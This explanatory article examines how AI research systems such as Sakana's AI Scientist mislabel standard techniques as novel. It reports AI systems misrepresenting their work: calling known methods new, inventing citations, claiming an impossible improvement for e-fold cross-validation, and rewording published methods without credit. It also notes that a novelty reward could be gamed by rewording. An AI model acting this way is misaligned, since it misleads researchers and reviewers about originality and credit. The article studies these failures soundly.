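# Novelty verification in AI-generated research, and why standard techniques get presented as new contributions

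## What a claim of novelty says, and how a known method can pass for a new one

Novelty verification means finding out whether an idea, method or result offered as new is already known. Journals, conferences and patent offices have long done this, mostly by asking people who know the field. It is now also needed in AI research systems, software that uses language models to carry out several steps of research, from the idea to the written paper. These systems propose their own topics, so they need a novelty check, a step that decides whether a generated idea is new enough to pursue. Sometimes the check lets through a standard technique, one so widely known in a field that practitioners use it without citing a source. The system may then write the technique up as its own finding.

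The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a widely discussed system of this kind. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery. The system has changed a good deal since. In March 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues) reported that one of the system's manuscripts had passed a first round of peer review.

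### Twelve ideas, all labelled novel

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist*, tested the 2024 version of the system on a topic they knew well, the energy use of recommender systems (programs that predict, for instance, how a viewer would rate a film). They ran it with the May 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their results apply only to that combination. The AI Scientist needed a working Python experiment, a short statement of the goal and a few seed ideas. The experiment trained FunkSVD, a simple recommendation algorithm, on a public set of 100,000 film ratings, and the prompt asked for novel ways to improve energy efficiency. The evaluators chose two seed ideas, adaptive learning rates and e-fold cross-validation.

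The system added ten ideas, and its novelty check labelled all twelve "novel". At least four of them were known:

- micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a way of grouping training examples
- hybrid matrix factorization, which mixes approaches to predicting ratings
- adaptive learning rates, which change the size of the training steps as training goes on (the evaluators knew this seed was old and included it to show the direction they wanted)
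- e-fold cross-validation

The last, e-fold cross-validation, is the most awkward. Cross-validation tests a model by splitting the data into a fixed number of parts and holding out each part in turn; the e-fold variant adjusts the number of parts to save computation. Beel and Baumgart had themselves co-written papers on it in 2024, which used that exact name and were on Semantic Scholar, the index the system searches.

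Four is a minimum, because the evaluators named examples and did not report a literature search for each idea, though they allowed that some of the ten might be new within recommender systems. In a footnote, Beel and colleagues add that the check flagged some ideas as not novel in earlier test runs. The seed ideas are also a slightly odd test because the input format required a novelty score for each of them (e-fold was entered with a 7), though the evaluators saw no sign that these scores affected anything. The experiment shows that known ideas can pass this check, including one with an exact match in the index, but it does not give an error rate.

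A small replication had a similar result. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* (July 2025), a student project in a machine-learning course at the University of Siegen, reran the system with the same language model and film ratings. Papoyan judged all five generated ideas to be already known, although the system had marked four of them as novel. His judgement was informal and rested on general knowledge of machine learning, so the figure deserves about as much weight as a knowledgeable reader's first impression, which still has some value for methods this familiar.

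The manuscripts made the old ideas look newer than they were. The seven from the first evaluation cited a median of five works each, and only five of the 34 citations dated from 2020 or later, so a reader who relied on the related-work sections would have had little to compare the ideas with. The e-fold manuscript cited none of the existing e-fold papers. It also reported that e-fold beat the conventional method, which is impossible by design because e-fold's only advantage is that it needs less computation. The system had left the number of parts fixed at two and had never rerun the baseline. The apparent improvement could help a known method pass for a new one, since readers expect a new method to improve on existing ones.

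### Micro-batching, worked through

The micro-batching idea repays a closer look, because one can check with a few lines of arithmetic that nothing in it is new.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the data. Each training example yields a gradient, which measures how the error on that example changes as a parameter changes. Plain gradient descent averages the gradients over all the data and moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction. With a lot of data every step is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the average from a random sample, which can be as small as one example. When the sample holds several examples, practitioners call it a mini-batch. Write *w* for a parameter, *η* for the step size (the "learning rate") and *g*₁, …, *g*_B for the gradients on a mini-batch of *B* examples. One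 step is then

*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + … + *g*_B) / *B*

A micro-batch is a piece of a mini-batch. When the whole mini-batch does not fit in memory, people compute the gradients one micro-batch at a time, add them to a running total, and update the parameters once at the end. This is usually called gradient accumulation. It is common enough that Forgather's *Optimizer Comparison*, a page of software documentation, lists it as one of three training modes in a benchmark.

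Suppose four examples have gradients 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5. If *w* is 10 and *η* is 0.1, the step takes *w* to 9.5. If we split the four into two micro-batches, the first pair has mean 3 and the second has mean 7. The mean of 3 and 7 is 5, so the step again takes *w* to 9.5.

The same holds for any numbers. With *K* micro-batches of *m* examples each, so that *Km* = *B*, averaging the *K* means divides the total by *m* and then by *K*, which is the same as dividing it by *B*. This requires two conditions. First, micro-batches of unequal size must be weighted by size. If one contains 2, 4 and 6 and another contains only 8, their means are 4 and 8. The plain average of those means is 6, but weighting them three to one gives the correct mean, 5. Second, the gradient on one example must not depend on which others share its batch, which is true of FunkSVD but not of some neural networks.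 When both conditions hold, the accumulated update is identical to the ordinary one apart from rounding. Accumulation saves memory, but the computer still has to calculate all four gradients, so it is far from obvious that it saves energy.

Another reading is that the program updates the parameters after each micro-batch. In the example, *w* moves from 10 to 9.7 after the first pair, and the program then computes the second pair's gradients at 9.7, where they may no longer be 6 and 8. The final value will usually differ from 9.5. This procedure is also a known method, mini-batch SGD with a batch size of two.

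It is unclear which reading is correct, because Beel and colleagues list the idea only by its title and there is no manuscript to check. Its experiment was one of five that never ran because of coding errors. The prior work they cite against it, a 2018 paper on mini-batching and averaging, fits the second reading somewhat better. In Papoyan's replication, the system did complete a paper on a similar idea, a "modified" SGD that uses mini-batches. It tried batch sizes such as 10, 20, 50 and 100 and found that accuracy stopped improving noticeably at around 50. This is ordinary mini-batch SGD plus a search for a good batch size, and the related-work section discussed the Transformer, a neural-network design irrelevant to the question. The choice between the readings hardly matters for the verdict on novelty, since both describe methods in common use well before 2024.

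### New at what date, and relative to what

A claim is new at a given date if no prior work contains it. Prior work means everything known at that date that bears on the claim, whether published or not. A piece of prior work contains the claim if an informed reader could take the claim from it without adding anything of substance, even if the wording differs.

A verdict on novelty can change with any of the terms. E-fold cross-validation was new when its inventors proposed it in 2024, but not when the AI Scientist later labelled it new. Pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little, is an old technique in machine learning, but the proposal to prune a matrix factorization might be new if compared only with the literature on recommender systems.

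The wording of the claim matters at least as much. The claim that micro-batching is a new way to train a model is false, but the claim that it cuts the energy FunkSVD uses on a particular dataset by a specific amount could well be new, if only because nobody has measured it. A paper usually makes several contribution claims, which are separate statements of what it adds, such as its problem, method and result. Some can be new while others are old, and a single label for the whole paper hides this.

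Under this definition, a single document containing the claim is enough to refute novelty, but no finite search can prove it. A program that outputs "novel" has established at most that its search found nothing it identified as the same idea, and the value of that result depends on how good the search and the matching were. Looking back on the project in 2026, Sakana AI describes the first release as having generated novel ideas. That may be a fair description relative to the abstracts that the system retrieved from Semantic Scholar and judged, but it was wrong in at least some of the cases that outsiders examined, given what a researcher in recommender systems knows.

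### Kinds of overlap

Not every overlap with prior work sinks a paper. It depends on what overlaps, and on which contribution claim the authors chose to make.

Renaming is the clearest case. The method is the same step for step and only the label differs, as with accumulated micro-batches and a full mini-batch. A paper can still be useful by pointing out that two methods are identical, so that people who use different vocabularies can read each other's work. But then that observation is the contribution, and the authors have to know the methods are identical and say so.

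A known method applied in a new field is harder to judge. Several of the AI Scientist's ideas were of this sort, such as a proposal to use pruning in matrix factorization, and Beel and colleagues called them incremental. Such a paper can offer new evidence that the method works in the new setting, fails there, or needs altering first. A report that the method works unchanged could be important if practitioners had good reason to doubt it, but it adds little if every competent practitioner would have assumed it.

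Much respectable research combines known parts in new ways. One of the papers in Papoyan's replication started SGD from a singular value decomposition, a textbook way of breaking a table of numbers into simpler factors, instead of the usual random values. Both techniques are old, but their combination could still be new. Checking that requires a separate search, and even an unpublished combination has to do something the parts don't do separately. Hybrid matrix factorization fails the first test because people had already combined those parts.

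Rediscovery and plagiarism, unlike the cases above, are defined by how the overlap arose. Either can produce a renamed method, a transferred one or a combination. Rediscovery is arriving at a result or method that prior work already contains, whether by independent derivation or by unacknowledged recall. An independent derivation has some value because it checks the original and may be shorter or clearer, but it does not earn credit for being first. Plagiarism is taking from a source and concealing it, and the copied part contributes nothing. Practitioners use standard techniques without citation every day, which is normally neither rediscovery nor plagiarism, but it becomes a problem when a paper calls the technique new.

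### A human precedent

People also make this mistake without software. Doctors who study how the body handles sugar measure a patient's blood glucose at intervals and use the area under the resulting curve to summarize the whole response. In *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, published in *Diabetes Care*, Tai (1994) calculated this area by dividing it into rectangles and triangles and adding up their areas. Tai called the method "Tai's Model".

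Suppose the reading is 5 at the start and 9 an hour later. The rectangle is 1 wide and 5 high, with area 5. The triangle on top of it is 1 wide and 4 high, with area 2. Together they make 7. The trapezoidal rule, which students meet in a first calculus course, multiplies the width by the average of the two heights: 1 × (5 + 9)/2, again 7. In general, for a strip of width *h* and heights *a* and *b*,

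*ha* + *h*(*b* − *a*)/2 = *h*(*a* + *b*)/2

so Tai's Model is the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers were using before 50 BCE. Baio (2014), in *Ground-breaking!?*, lists four things that the paper claimed for its method. One was that it could handle unequal gaps between measurements, where other formulas supposedly required equal ones. This sounds like a specific and modest addition. But each strip in the formula above has its own *h*, so the old rule covers that claim too.

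Readers quickly noticed, and several wrote to the journal. Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson titled their letter "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". According to Tai's published reply, as quoted in the online discussion *Medical researcher discovers integration, gets 75 citations*, she had worked out the method in front of her statistical advisor 14 years before publication and thought the concept "obviously common sense". Colleagues began using it and called it "Tai's formula", but they could not cite an unpublished work, so she submitted it at their request. On this account, the episode was an independent rediscovery that was given a new name, not plagiarism.

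Tai also argued that she had put the idea into a form that people could readily apply. The mathematicians Stephan Garcia and Steven Miller retorted that every calculus book does the same. They are right about the books, but her defence perhaps had more merit than they allowed. A year after her paper, Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) observed in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* that many investigators in the field seemed unclear about such areas, and reviewed how to calculate and interpret them. An article that explained the trapezoidal rule to diabetes researchers under its own name could have been useful. Tai's claim to a new model failed, but her paper still had more than 500 citations by March 2025.

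### Retrieval and comparison

A novelty check has two steps, whether a person or a program does it. Retrieval finds candidate prior work, and comparison decides whether any of it already contains the idea. Either step can fail while the other works, and both failures produce the label "novel", so a reader can't tell from the label which step failed.

Beel and colleagues suspect that the AI Scientist went wrong by matching keywords without any deeper synthesis of the research. This is plausible for micro-batching, because much of the relevant literature uses the terms "mini-batches" or "gradient accumulation", and a search for the system's own phrase could easily miss it. The explanation fits e-fold cross-validation less well, since the seed idea and the published papers shared the same distinctive name and a keyword search should have found them. Perhaps retrieval failed, either because the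 system never searched for the name or because the index ranked other papers above the right ones. Or perhaps the search returned the right abstracts and the language model did not recognise the idea in them. The evaluation does not report which of these happened, so it is unclear whether the system needs better retrieval or a better way of comparing ideas with the papers it retrieves.

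## Why language models offer known techniques as new

When a language model presents a known method as new, it does so before any novelty check runs. There are at least five explanations for this error, and they can all be true at once. Only parts of them are supported by experiments.

### Recall without a source

Training adjusts a language model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Thousands of pages about gradient accumulation all adjust the same parameters, and training does not ordinarily record what each page contributed. The finished model can write out the steps of the method without any link to a document. It may also have learned an inventor's name if the training text often puts the name next to the method, but this helps little with standard techniques because many of the pages about them gave no source.

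In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that suitable prompts can make a language model reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, expects the same of ideas, so that a model trained on research papers will repeat their proofs and research directions in new words and without credit. The model cannot reliably add the credit afterwards, and it often invents references when users ask for them. Mossel also describes a less obvious route, in which a cautious model reports only that it searched and found nothing, and the user then declares the result new.

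Experiments support the view that language models often fail to connect ideas to their sources. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked language models for research proposals with citations. In the cases they examined by hand, the models typically cited a few well-known papers. Gupta and Pruthi also quote a 2024 finding by Asai and colleagues that 78–90% of the papers cited by models without a search tool did not exist. They tested whether models without a search tool could recognise disguised versions of published papers as copies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 1.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 32.7%, although GPT-4o had written the disguised versions.

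Mossel does not test whether what holds for sentences also holds for ideas. He also concedes that models sometimes attribute their sources correctly, and that common knowledge needs no attribution, so using most standard techniques without credit is not plagiarism.

### Recall or fresh derivation

Alternatively, the model may have worked the method out itself, which is quite plausible for simple methods. For example, anyone who runs out of memory and knows that an average can be computed in pieces could easily arrive at micro-batching. Recalling a known method and deriving it both count as rediscovery, but they call for different remedies. A record of training sources might expose a recalled method, but exposing a derived one requires a literature search. Many AI research systems also retrieve papers before they generate ideas, so the method may come from the prompt, a possibility that gets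 less attention.

Mossel treats a near-duplicate in the training data as decisive evidence, which is too strong. A near-duplicate shows that the model could have recalled the method, but the model may still have rederived it, as a student can rederive a proof they once read. Failing to find a near-duplicate also proves little because, as Mossel notes, the data may contain the idea in another formulation or language.

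Dates offer a better test in some cases. If the prior work appeared only after the model's training data ended, and the system had no search tool that could reach it, the model cannot have recalled it. Gupta and Pruthi asked their experts to consider only sources available by April 2024, which they give as the cut-off for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind most of the documents in their study. That was sensible for finding plagiarism, but it means the model could have seen every match they count. Their instructions asked experts to put close matches from after the cut-off in a comments box, and those matches would point to independent derivation. Mossel suggests, but does not run, a statistical version that compares how well a model produces older and newer results. A sharp drop at the cut-off would suggest recall, provided the newer results are not simply harder.

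Another approach is to trace the output to the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data runs to about 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual of them, about one for every 20 tokens of output.
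3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the prompt and the answer.

The tool takes about four and a half seconds to process a typical answer. In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem, and the tool found in the training data the model's formula for the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. The warning applies here because there are few ways to write that formula, so the model's output could match the training data without being recalled from it.

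Low overlap is not decisive either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same tool to an OLMo model's moral reasoning and found little verbatim overlap in any language. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the wording, but the tool could miss a paraphrased argument. It also needs the full training data, which the big commercial developers do not publish, so it cannot settle the cases involving GPT-4o or Claude. Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to release the training code, searchable training data, the model and the full transcript. The transcript is the easiest of these to provide, and it would at least show whether the method came from the prompt.

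The cleanest way to test whether a model recalled a technique or worked it out is to change the training data. In one experiment, *TRAK* (2023) used a benchmark that compares a model before and after extra training on a known set of abstracts, and picks out the facts that the model gets right only afterwards. A similar test for methods would train two copies of a model, one without any text on a given technique, and see whether both propose it. For a standard technique, this would mean removing thousands of documents, some of which never name it. Without such a test, recall (from training or from the prompt) seems the likelier explanation when a proposal matches a specific paper at every step. For something as simple as micro-batching, it is unclear whether the model recalled the technique or worked it out.

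### "Resonance graph" for "adjacency matrix"

The best-documented match of that kind involves "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a research proposal about estimating how far one can trust a language model's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it for a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which includes it as one of four example proposals. Gupta and Pruthi found that it maps step by step onto *Generating with Confidence*, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023).

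| Step | The proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Generate five solutions to the same problem | Generate several responses to the same question |
| Compare | Check the solutions against each other in pairs | Measure the similarity of every pair of responses |
| Combine | Build a "resonance graph" | Build a weighted adjacency matrix |
| Score | Run PageRank on the graph | Compute degrees, or other quantities derived from the matrix |
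| Calibrate | Turn the scores into calibrated confidence | Turn the scores into probabilities by a simple calibration |

"Resonance graph" and "weighted adjacency matrix" are two names for the same information. Suppose a model answers a question three times, twice with "Canberra" and once with "Sydney". The two Canberra answers have an agreement score of 0.9, and each has a score of 0.1 with the Sydney answer. The weighted adjacency matrix is the table of these scores. The resonance graph is a drawing of that table, with the answers as dots and the scores on the lines between them.

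An answer's degree is the sum of its agreements. Leaving out each answer's agreement with itself, the degrees are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2. Lin and colleagues treat a high degree as a sign that the answer is reliable. To measure uncertainty for the whole question, they use what *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a later comparison of such methods, describes as the average distance between all the answers. Uncertainty increases as the answers disagree more.

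The scoring step is the only one where the methods seem to differ. PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, scores each dot by the share of time a walker would spend there when moving from dot to dot with a preference for heavier lines. If agreement is the same in both directions, a walker who only follows lines spends time at each dot in exact proportion to its degree, which here gives 45%, 45% and 9%. The usual version adds random jumps. With a jump on 15% of moves, the shares become about 44%, 44% and 12%, and the ranking of the answers stays the same.

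PageRank loses information about how strongly the answers agree overall, because its shares always add up to 100%. Three answers get a third each whether they all agree at 0.9 or at 0.1. Their degrees would be 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and a measure of uncertainty should pick up that difference. Taken by itself, the proposal's one change to the earlier method makes it worse.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists several published methods that build a graph of answers and differ in how they weight its edges or what they compute from it. By that standard, the PageRank version might be called a small variant rather than a "direct copy". A human author could have written it up that way, but would have had to cite Lin and colleagues and compare the two methods. The proposal did neither. Gupta and Pruthi report that Lin and colleagues read the proposal and confirmed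 the match.

A paper that Sakana AI showcased from the 2024 AI Scientist used a gating mechanism identical to one that Park and colleagues had published that year, and its "diversity loss" closely resembled their "diffusion prior loss". The system had run 20 rounds of literature search for citations but did not cite Park and colleagues.

Gupta and Pruthi suggest that such rewording may be adversarial, in that the model has learned to disguise existing work. Neither case requires that explanation. The generator in Si and colleagues' study also produced "Semantic Fractal Decomposition", which breaks a question into parts and combines the confidence in each, and "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", which puts related languages into a translation prompt. It seems to coin grand names from physics or geometry whether or not the idea comes from existing work. People paraphrase too. Si and colleagues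 discarded one of the 50 ideas they collected from human researchers because it was essentially a reworded abstract.

Changed wording can make a source much harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tracing tool OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name splits a matching stretch in two, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first far less often than a competing method.

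Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, found a related effect in prose. They scored a text's originality by the share of it that one could not piece together from snippets in 900 million web documents. For novels, human authors scored 52.2% higher than language models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 when only exact matches counted, and 102.5% higher when close paraphrases also counted. So exact matching missed a good deal of overlap in the machine text. The researchers add that overlap does not prove that a model memorized a particular document.

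The evidence that rewording hides matches in code and prose comes from experiments. For research methods, the evidence includes worked cases and a study by Gupta and Pruthi of 50 AI-generated documents. In 24% of them, experts found copying or heavy borrowing that the source authors then confirmed.

### What the prompt asks for

Eight of the twelve research topics that Gupta and Pruthi gave the generator begin with the word "Novel", as in "Novel AI-assisted formal proof generation methods". The generated ideas also follow a fixed form with sections for existing methods, motivation and a proposed method. The form has no obvious place to write that a standard technique would do, and a model fills in each section whether or not it has anything new to put there. In the idea about fractals, the section on existing methods describes current approaches as typically "flat" but cites no paper.

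This is a reasonable account of where the language of discovery comes from, but the experiments test only half of it. Lu, Sclar and colleagues told ChatGPT to "be bold and creative", among other encouragements, and found no significant difference in how much its stories overlapped with existing text. Asking for originality apparently did little to produce it. No one has yet tested whether asking also produces false claims of originality. One could run the same system with and without the word "novel" in its prompt, give it the option of recommending a standard technique, and count how often it presents one as new.

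### Scores that favour known methods

Some systems run experiments and keep the changes that improve a score, such as accuracy or energy use. Standard techniques became standard largely because they improve such scores on many problems, so trying them first makes sense for a system that can run only a few trials. A genuinely new method often needs adjustment before it beats the baseline, so a system that drops whatever fails at the first attempt will often discard it.

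The evidence for this is thin. In Papoyan's replication, the AI Scientist tried several batch sizes and settled on a good one, which is the sort of result the argument predicts. But it had proposed mini-batches from the start, so the score cannot be why it chose them. Mossel mentions a parallel from materials science, GNoME, an AI system that searched for stable crystals and was credited in 2023 with 2.2 million new structures. By his account, Cheetham and Seshadri later showed that a significant portion were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds. Making small changes to a stable compound is an easy way to find another stable one. However, GNoME is not a language model, and the criticism does not show that the score caused the problem. A direct test would check whether known methods make up a larger share of the ideas a system keeps after its experiments than of the ideas it proposes.

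Selecting ideas for novelty can favor known ideas that have been reworded. For example, if 40 of 50 known ideas use the usual vocabulary and 10 are reworded, a check that catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second lets through 4 plain ideas and 9 reworded ones. The check removes most of the known ideas, but the reworded ones go from a fifth of the total to more than two thirds. If developers then use the check's results as a reward in training, the model can raise its reward by rewording known ideas, which is much easier than producing a new one.

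The arithmetic of selection is sound, but the size of its effect in a real system has not been measured. The check in Si and colleagues' pipeline removes only about 1% of proposals. The documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts scored as direct copies had all passed a check of this kind, but a filter that rejects so little can hardly have changed the share of copies much. An earlier stage, a tournament in which proposals compete in pairs, selects more strongly. Measuring its effect would require comparing the rate of copying among winners and losers, which Gupta and Pruthi did not do.

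### How generated ideas differ from human ones

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) examines the broader question of what kinds of ideas models produce. The researchers collected 11,683 published papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier works to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and generated ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those assigned by two of the researchers.

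Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas set out to bridge separate literatures or methods, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of generated ideas and 5.1% of human ones. For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to a single sentence and looked at the main verb. It was "integrate" in 34.2% of the generated ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" appeared in 0.92% of generated ideas and 9.13% of human ones.

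These figures bear on how rediscovery might happen, though they do not measure novelty, since a combination of known parts can be new. Given the same papers, those two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced ideas that were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). If models from different developers converge like this, there is a fair chance that some researcher has already had the same idea. The pattern also lends some support to derivation, since a model that routinely combines two nearby methods will sometimes arrive at a published combination without any memory of the paper. This support is weak because similar training data could also explain the convergence.

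The comparison somewhat favors the humans. Their ideas had survived peer review, while the models had one attempt. Chen and colleagues also chose the earlier works because those works had led to the humans' ideas. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers, which is close to asking for ideas that connect them, but Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and report that the models still preferred such ideas.

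Having two of the models read the full papers and write their own summaries did not help either, and their ideas moved slightly further from the human distribution. Extended reasoning had a larger effect in the same direction. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B's share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 52.2% to 59.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured bridges, even though the annotator rated its proposals slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, so well-written proposals are poor evidence that a model's ideas are varied.

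Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactive agents and other workflows might narrow the gap. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five workflows by having six experts each rate five proposals from 0 to 5. A workflow that drafts a plan and then criticises it had the lowest average novelty, at 2.17. Two workflows tied for the highest, at 4.17. One was modelled on Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents debate, and the other loads many abstracts into Gemini 3 Pro. Each average is based on six ratings. At least two of the workflows also used different underlying models, so the differences in novelty may not be due to the workflows.

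The high scores don't show that such workflows can reduce plagiarism, although Saraogi and colleagues take them as evidence that they can. Their experts rated how original each proposal seemed, and the study included no systematic search for sources. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study also judged novelty, and none of them spotted the source of "Semantic Resonance". A workflow that was better at disguising copied ideas would also earn high ratings. Saraogi and colleagues leave a direct comparison with the literature to future work.

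## How AI research systems check their own ideas for novelty

Most AI research systems run some kind of novelty check after proposing an idea and before starting experiments. This check matters a good deal if the language model often proposes known methods. The designs differ widely, and in several of them failing the check has no consequences.

### The first AI Scientist

In their 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues printed the prompts for the original check. The model receives the idea as a title and a short outline of the experiment, along with the task description and the starting code. The prompt tells it to act as an ambitious PhD student and a harsh critic. The check then runs as a loop:

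1. The model thinks briefly about the idea and writes a search query.
2. Semantic Scholar returns up to ten papers with their abstracts.
3. The model reads them and either announces a decision or writes another query.
4. The loop ends when the model decides, or after ten rounds.
5. The program looks in the model's output for the words "Decision made: novel" or "Decision made: not novel", and discards the ideas that fail.

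The prompt tells the model to call an idea novel if, "after sufficient searching", it has found no paper that overlaps significantly with it. The prompt does not define "sufficient", and the format allows the model to decide in any round, including the first, before it has seen any search results.

Published accounts disagree about what happens to an idea when ten rounds pass without a decision. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the idea counts as novel, while *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released program rejects it. The second account is probably right, because Liu and colleagues adapted the code to test it.

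According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. This makes retrieval depend on the link between ideas and sources, which language models often lack, though the advice may be sound for the search engine. A standard technique may also have no obvious paper to name.

Lu and colleagues ran the system on three topics: diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), small language models, and "grokking", a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new data. These are the numbers of ideas that passed:

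| Model | Diffusion | Language modelling | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 51 | 50 of 52 | 47 of 51 |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 51 | 44 of 52 | 51 of 51 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 of 51 | 37 of 52 | 46 of 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 of 51 | 41 of 52 | 36 of 51 |

Of 616 ideas, 515 (84%) passed. The differences between models are hard to interpret because each model judged its own ideas. Llama may have applied a stricter standard than Claude, or it may have generated worse ideas.

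The totals include the seed ideas that people wrote as examples. One seed for the grokking topic was to vary the batch size during training, which Lu and colleagues describe as a basic idea. It had a novelty score of 4 out of 10, but the check still labelled it novel.

### Comparing the idea with one paper at a time

The pipeline that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built in 2024 removes most of its ideas before it searches for prior work on any of them. It generates about 4,000 ideas and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If two embeddings have a similarity above 0.8, the pipeline drops one of the ideas, which leaves about 200. This step removes repetition within the batch but does not check whether somebody else has already published an idea. A tournament then ranks the remaining ideas on criteria that exclude novelty.

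According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the novelty check is a literature filter that takes the full proposal of one or two pages and searches with keywords chosen by a language model. For each abstract it examines, the model checks whether the paper addresses the same problem with the same approach. If even one does, the filter rejects the proposal and attaches the matching paper as evidence. In the version that Liu and colleagues ran, the model wrote one to three queries and added the title as another. It took ten results for each query, scored the papers from 1 to 10 and compared the top five with the idea.

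This check has an advantage over the AI Scientist's loop, because a person can read the named paper and see whether the rejection was fair. However, it rejects an idea only if both the problem and the approach match earlier work, so a standard technique applied to a new problem should pass.

The filter's strictness seems to depend heavily on the model and the papers it is given. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals in the original pipeline, but it rejected nearly everything in a common test in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

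Chain-of-Ideas, an idea generator from 2025, uses a similar comparison inside a loop. The model writes up to three queries and reads the titles and abstracts of up to five results for each, at most 15 papers in total. If the search finds nothing, the idea passes. Otherwise, the model decides whether any of the papers contains essentially the same idea, by a standard that Liu and colleagues describe as close to plagiarism. If one does, the system returns that paper and a summary of it to the generator, which tries again.

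The loop has no limit on attempts, so it runs until an idea passes. Suppose that every idea the model can produce on a topic is already known, and that the check catches 90% of them. The system will then take ten attempts on average to produce a known idea that passes. A real generator may do better, since it gets feedback on what to avoid, but it could respond by changing the method or just the wording. Apart from a small pilot on rejections and costs, Liu and colleagues leave the effect of such loops on the final ideas to future work.

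### Ratings and word counts

ResearchAgent, another system from 2025, develops a problem, a method and an experiment, and takes each through three rounds of criticism and revision. One of the criteria is originality, which a language model rates from 1 to 5 with written comments. The system uses the ratings to guide revisions and help choose the best version, but it has no minimum score that an idea must reach. The reviewing model doesn't search for related work. It relies on the papers that the system collected when generating the idea, and it doesn't have abstracts for the cited references.

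AutoResearchClaw (2026) searches for papers with up to five queries and 15 results per query, then adds papers from an earlier stage. It compares texts without a language model. Its main measure is the Jaccard index, the number of keywords two texts share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. Based on this comparison, it advises a human user to proceed, differentiate the idea from existing work, or abort.

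Comparing keywords can miss a paper that contains the same method as the idea being checked. Suppose an idea about micro-batching has the keywords "micro-batching", "gradient", "descent", "energy" and "recommender", and a paper on gradient accumulation has "gradient", "accumulation", "memory", "neural" and "network". They share one of nine distinct keywords, a score of 0.11. A paper on saving energy in recommender systems by pruning might have "pruning", "gradient", "descent", "energy" and "recommender", and so share four of six distinct keywords with the idea, a score of 0.67. Liu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.25 in their test, so on keywords alone the pruning paper would count as a match and the gradient accumulation paper, which contains the method, would not.

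### The Idea Novelty Checker

Shahid and colleagues designed their checker, published in July 2025, partly in response to the AI Scientist's failure on micro-batching. They argue that keyword search misses papers that use other words, and that a model handed more than 100 papers at once may overlook its instructions. Their system collects papers widely and then narrows them down:

1. A language model writes keywords and possible titles, and the system searches Semantic Scholar with them.
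2. A separate search takes the whole idea as its input and looks for similar passages of about 500 words inside papers. If the user supplied papers to start from, the system also adds papers related to those.
3. The system compares the embedding of the idea with that of each paper and keeps the closest ones (100, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues).
4. A language model ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application domain. Papers that match on everything come first, followed by papers with the same domain and purpose.
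5. Another model call compares the idea with the top ten. It returns "novel" or "not novel" with reasons that refer to the papers, guided by examples that experts have labelled.

The passage search is a sensible answer to the vocabulary problem because it does not depend on the model guessing the right term. Ranking by mechanism could also bring up a paper that uses the same method for another purpose, although papers from the same domain take priority.

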